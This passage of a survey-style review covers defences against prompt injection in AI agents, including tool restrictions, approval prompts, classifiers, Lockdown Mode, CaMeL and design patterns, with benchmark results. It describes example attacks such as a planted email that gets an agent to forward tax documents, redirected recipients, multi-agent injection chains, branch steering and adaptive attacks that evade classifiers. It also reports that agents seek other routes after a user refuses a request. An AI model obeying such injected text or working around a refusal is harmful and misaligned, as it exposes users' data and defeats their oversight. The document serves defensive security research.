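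The same paper shows that the choice of restriction greatly affects how many tasks the agent can complete. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 4.3% of the time, and the agent completed 86.6% of its tasks. When one defence had the agent choose its tools in advance and disabled the rest, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks. With the check on tool calls, 0.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 79.7% of its tasks. All three attacks that got past the check changed the user's password.

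### Confirmation before consequential actions

The Atlas agent is supposed to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In the tax case, the user would see a request to forward documents to a strange address and could refuse. Chrome always asks before its agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, because ordinary software compares the address with a fixed list. This check works even if the model is fooled. Parker writes more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause" before a payment or a message. A check that relies on a model to notice a consequential action may fail.

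Confirmation takes the user's time and attention, and people who see many prompts stop reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only three of 16 people who use AI agents said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions went through without anyone looking at them, often because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

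If an injection hijacks the agent in 4% of attempts and the user approves half of the resulting requests out of habit, asking for confirmation only lowers the attack's success rate to 2%. Repeated approval is also poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, suggests that it may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working. Refusing a request may not prevent the action either, because agents often look for another way to do what the user has just refused. One interviewee in the study had refused several requests and could no longer tell whether the agent respected the intended limit.

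Even an attentive user may not have enough information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information they need may lie outside the action awaiting approval. If a hijacked agent first copied the tax documents into a file named "summary", a later request to share that file would look harmless. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some products instead ask the user to approve a whole plan. In the tax example, the user could approve reading the mail and writing a summary, and software could block everything else.

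### Narrow requests and content classifiers

Narrow requests and content classifiers mainly lower the chance of a hijacking but do little to limit the harm if one happens. OpenAI advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside content, and found that attacks succeeded more often when requests were vaguer. Against an unprotected agent based on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates for the two more precise kinds of request were 63.9% and 43.3%. The groups contained different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole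 difference. A user who has to spell out every step also gains little from having an agent. The request in the tax case was already fairly precise, so asking users to be precise would not have prevented the loss.

A content classifier is a model that screens text before the agent uses it and removes or blocks suspected injections. Ma and colleagues tested several against an adaptive attacker, which revised its injections for six rounds and learned only whether they had worked. A classifier called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on the GPT-4o mini agent, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. With PIGuard or another classifier, ProtectAI, the agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the classifiers removed harmless text that the agents needed.

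OpenAI reports that classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks. Recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. A classifier can still stop the crude injections that are common on the web. Chrome runs one alongside the agent and blocks actions based on text that the classifier flags, although Parker acknowledges that it cannot flag everything.

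### Limits on where data can go

A check on outgoing data may be the last chance to stop a theft once an agent has been fooled. OpenAI says that most attacks on ChatGPT try to send private information from a conversation to a third party, and that most of those it knows about fail because the trained model refuses. When the model doesn't refuse, a system called Safe Url tries to detect when information from the conversation is about to be sent out. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to continue. Chrome's agent can open addresses written by the model only if they are known and public.

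OpenAI announced a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of web pages, so no injection, however persuasive, can make its browsing send live requests outside OpenAI's network.

Lockdown Mode removes major features, including all of agent mode and Deep Research. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* recommends the setting only for people who handle sensitive data. It also warns that data could still leak through apps that remain enabled or through unforeseen combinations of features. The setting does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An injection in an uploaded file can also still cause a wrong answer.

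### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Some researchers have redesigned the agent so that untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses its actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 proposal for an agent with two language models. A privileged model plans the work and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, who made the earlier proposal, explains how CaMeL extends it:

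1. The privileged model receives the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter labels each stored value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor to CaMeL, explains that the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. Values calculated from it inherit this history.
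5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

In the tax case, the program would fetch the unread emails, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the user the result. The privileged model writes this program before the attacker's email is opened, and the program contains no command to forward anything. The email may fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot send mail, so the worst result is a misleading summary.

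The labels matter when a task does involve sending something. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder. An attacker who wrote that email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. With the 2023 design, the reminder would go to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter labels the address as coming from an email, so it can apply a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients and asks the user about any others. The user still has to confirm some actions, but only when a policy requires it.

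### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan based on trusted information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it cannot add a new one. The guarantee holds for every wording of an injection, including those that no attacker model would generate.

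The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it would not cover a user who pastes in an article with a hidden instruction. Protection against stolen or altered data also requires someone to write correct policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens users, and that frequent confirmations can tire them.

The interpreter must also track every influence of untrusted data, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that CaMeL's interpreter does not. Suppose a program sets a value to "not approved" and changes it only if an email contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is missing, the email has still determined the outcome, but the interpreter may still label the value as trusted, an error that a better interpreter could avoid.

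Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger gap in systems where one agent gives work to others. They protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent retrieved the applicants' data, which contained an injection. The second put a summary of the data into its instructions for the third. The third treated those instructions as its user's request and also sent the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately.

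### What CaMeL costs

An agent that plans everything in advance cannot respond freely to what it reads. If a user asks it to follow the steps on a company wiki, the privileged model has to write its program without knowing the steps. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that in most of the tasks their protected agents failed, the need for another action became clear only after a tool returned its result.

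On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, protecting agents with CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. More capable models seem to write better plans, so the loss may continue to fall. But these agents ran without any security policies, and adding them could block more tasks.

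Other tests show larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design, which lets the agent choose its next action after each result, completed 59. The CaMeL test used an adapted version of its published code. Setup can matter a great deal, because CaMeL's privileged model has to know the format of each tool's output before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

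### Six design patterns

CaMeL tries to protect an agent that can do many kinds of task. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend building agents for narrower purposes. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to apply it:

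| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's own message |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
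| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model without tools reads | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

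A map-reduce agent could, for example, search a folder for invoices and email them to an accountant. A malicious file could be mistaken for an invoice, but it could not make the agent send other files. For the tax case, planning before reading would be enough. The patterns reduce an agent's usefulness only a little when the developer knows in advance what it will need to do, but much more when users expect it to handle unforeseen tasks.

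### Successors and products

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with a branch for each outcome it predicted. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks.

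Foerster and colleagues report that this design retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, counting a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. With this protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62 of 109 test tasks within five attempts but only 31 on the first. The design also left a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, the agent could click on an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice, because its plan already included closing such notices. Extra checks stopped some versions of this attack but not all.

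Other successors give up some of CaMeL's strictness to complete more tasks. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that can hold back the effects of an agent's actions. Attacks on it succeeded 1.7% of the time. The agent completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3% without protection. When attacks were present, it completed 37.1% of the users' tasks, compared with 55.5% without protection.

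Parker writes that CaMeL also partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a second model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature. The critic sees the user's goal and basic information about the action, but no unfiltered web content. In the tax case, it could reject an attempt to forward documents because the user asked only for a summary.

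Chrome's design does not provide CaMeL's guarantee, because its main model still reads web pages before choosing its next action, and the critic can misjudge that action. A forged approval for a refund would be especially hard for the critic to catch, since paying the refund might fit the user's goal. Parker gives no success rates, so it is unclear how much protection the critic adds.

### Enforced limits or trained resistance

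Many security researchers trust only limits outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Willison objects to defences that rely on more AI because attackers look for the cases that get through. In his view, "in application security 99% is a failing grade". His objection also applies to training a model to resist attacks.

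The argument for trained resistance is that people want agents to do tasks that depend on outside content. OpenAI argues that a browser agent is useful because it is general, and Ma and colleagues observe that typical requests leave details for the agent to find in outside content. If a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list, for example, the list has to determine what the agent does. Strictly separating outside text from the choice of actions would prevent the task, while a trained model can at least try to tell a reasonable item from a malicious one.

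Both sides favour some restrictions on agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they propose narrower agents. OpenAI turns off agent mode when a user asks for its strictest protection. It also recommends limiting the damage a successful attack can do, as a company limits the refunds a customer service employee can give. The remaining disagreement is about whether to offer agents for open-ended work when no one can guarantee their safety.

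There is a strong case for enforcing limits wherever the user's request makes clear what the agent won't need. For example, an agent that only has to write a summary doesn't need to be able to send mail. Some broader limits also interfere little with ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues tested Progent, which restricts tool calls to those that fit the user's request. It reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini from 52.4% to 7.7%, and lowered ordinary task completion by at most seven percentage points on any model. For open-ended work, the defence has to rely more on trained resistance, and users have to accept more risk.

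### Tests of trained models with enforced limits

Peters-Gill and colleagues provide one of the few direct tests of newer models with and without CaMeL. They ran 949 attack cases per model in a version of AgentDojo where several agents work together. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
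| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made the largest difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models that attackers hijacked most often. For Claude Fable 5, it stopped about 14 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red, resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test could not show any benefit to weigh against the tasks that CaMeL would keep it from completing. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may be due to the attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public test.

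In Anthropic's computer-use tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded more than half the time despite added safeguards. A more informative test would let an attacker like GPT-Red adapt to the same trained model with and without strict limits on the agent's access and actions, and count how many documents the attacker stole and how many tasks the agent finished.
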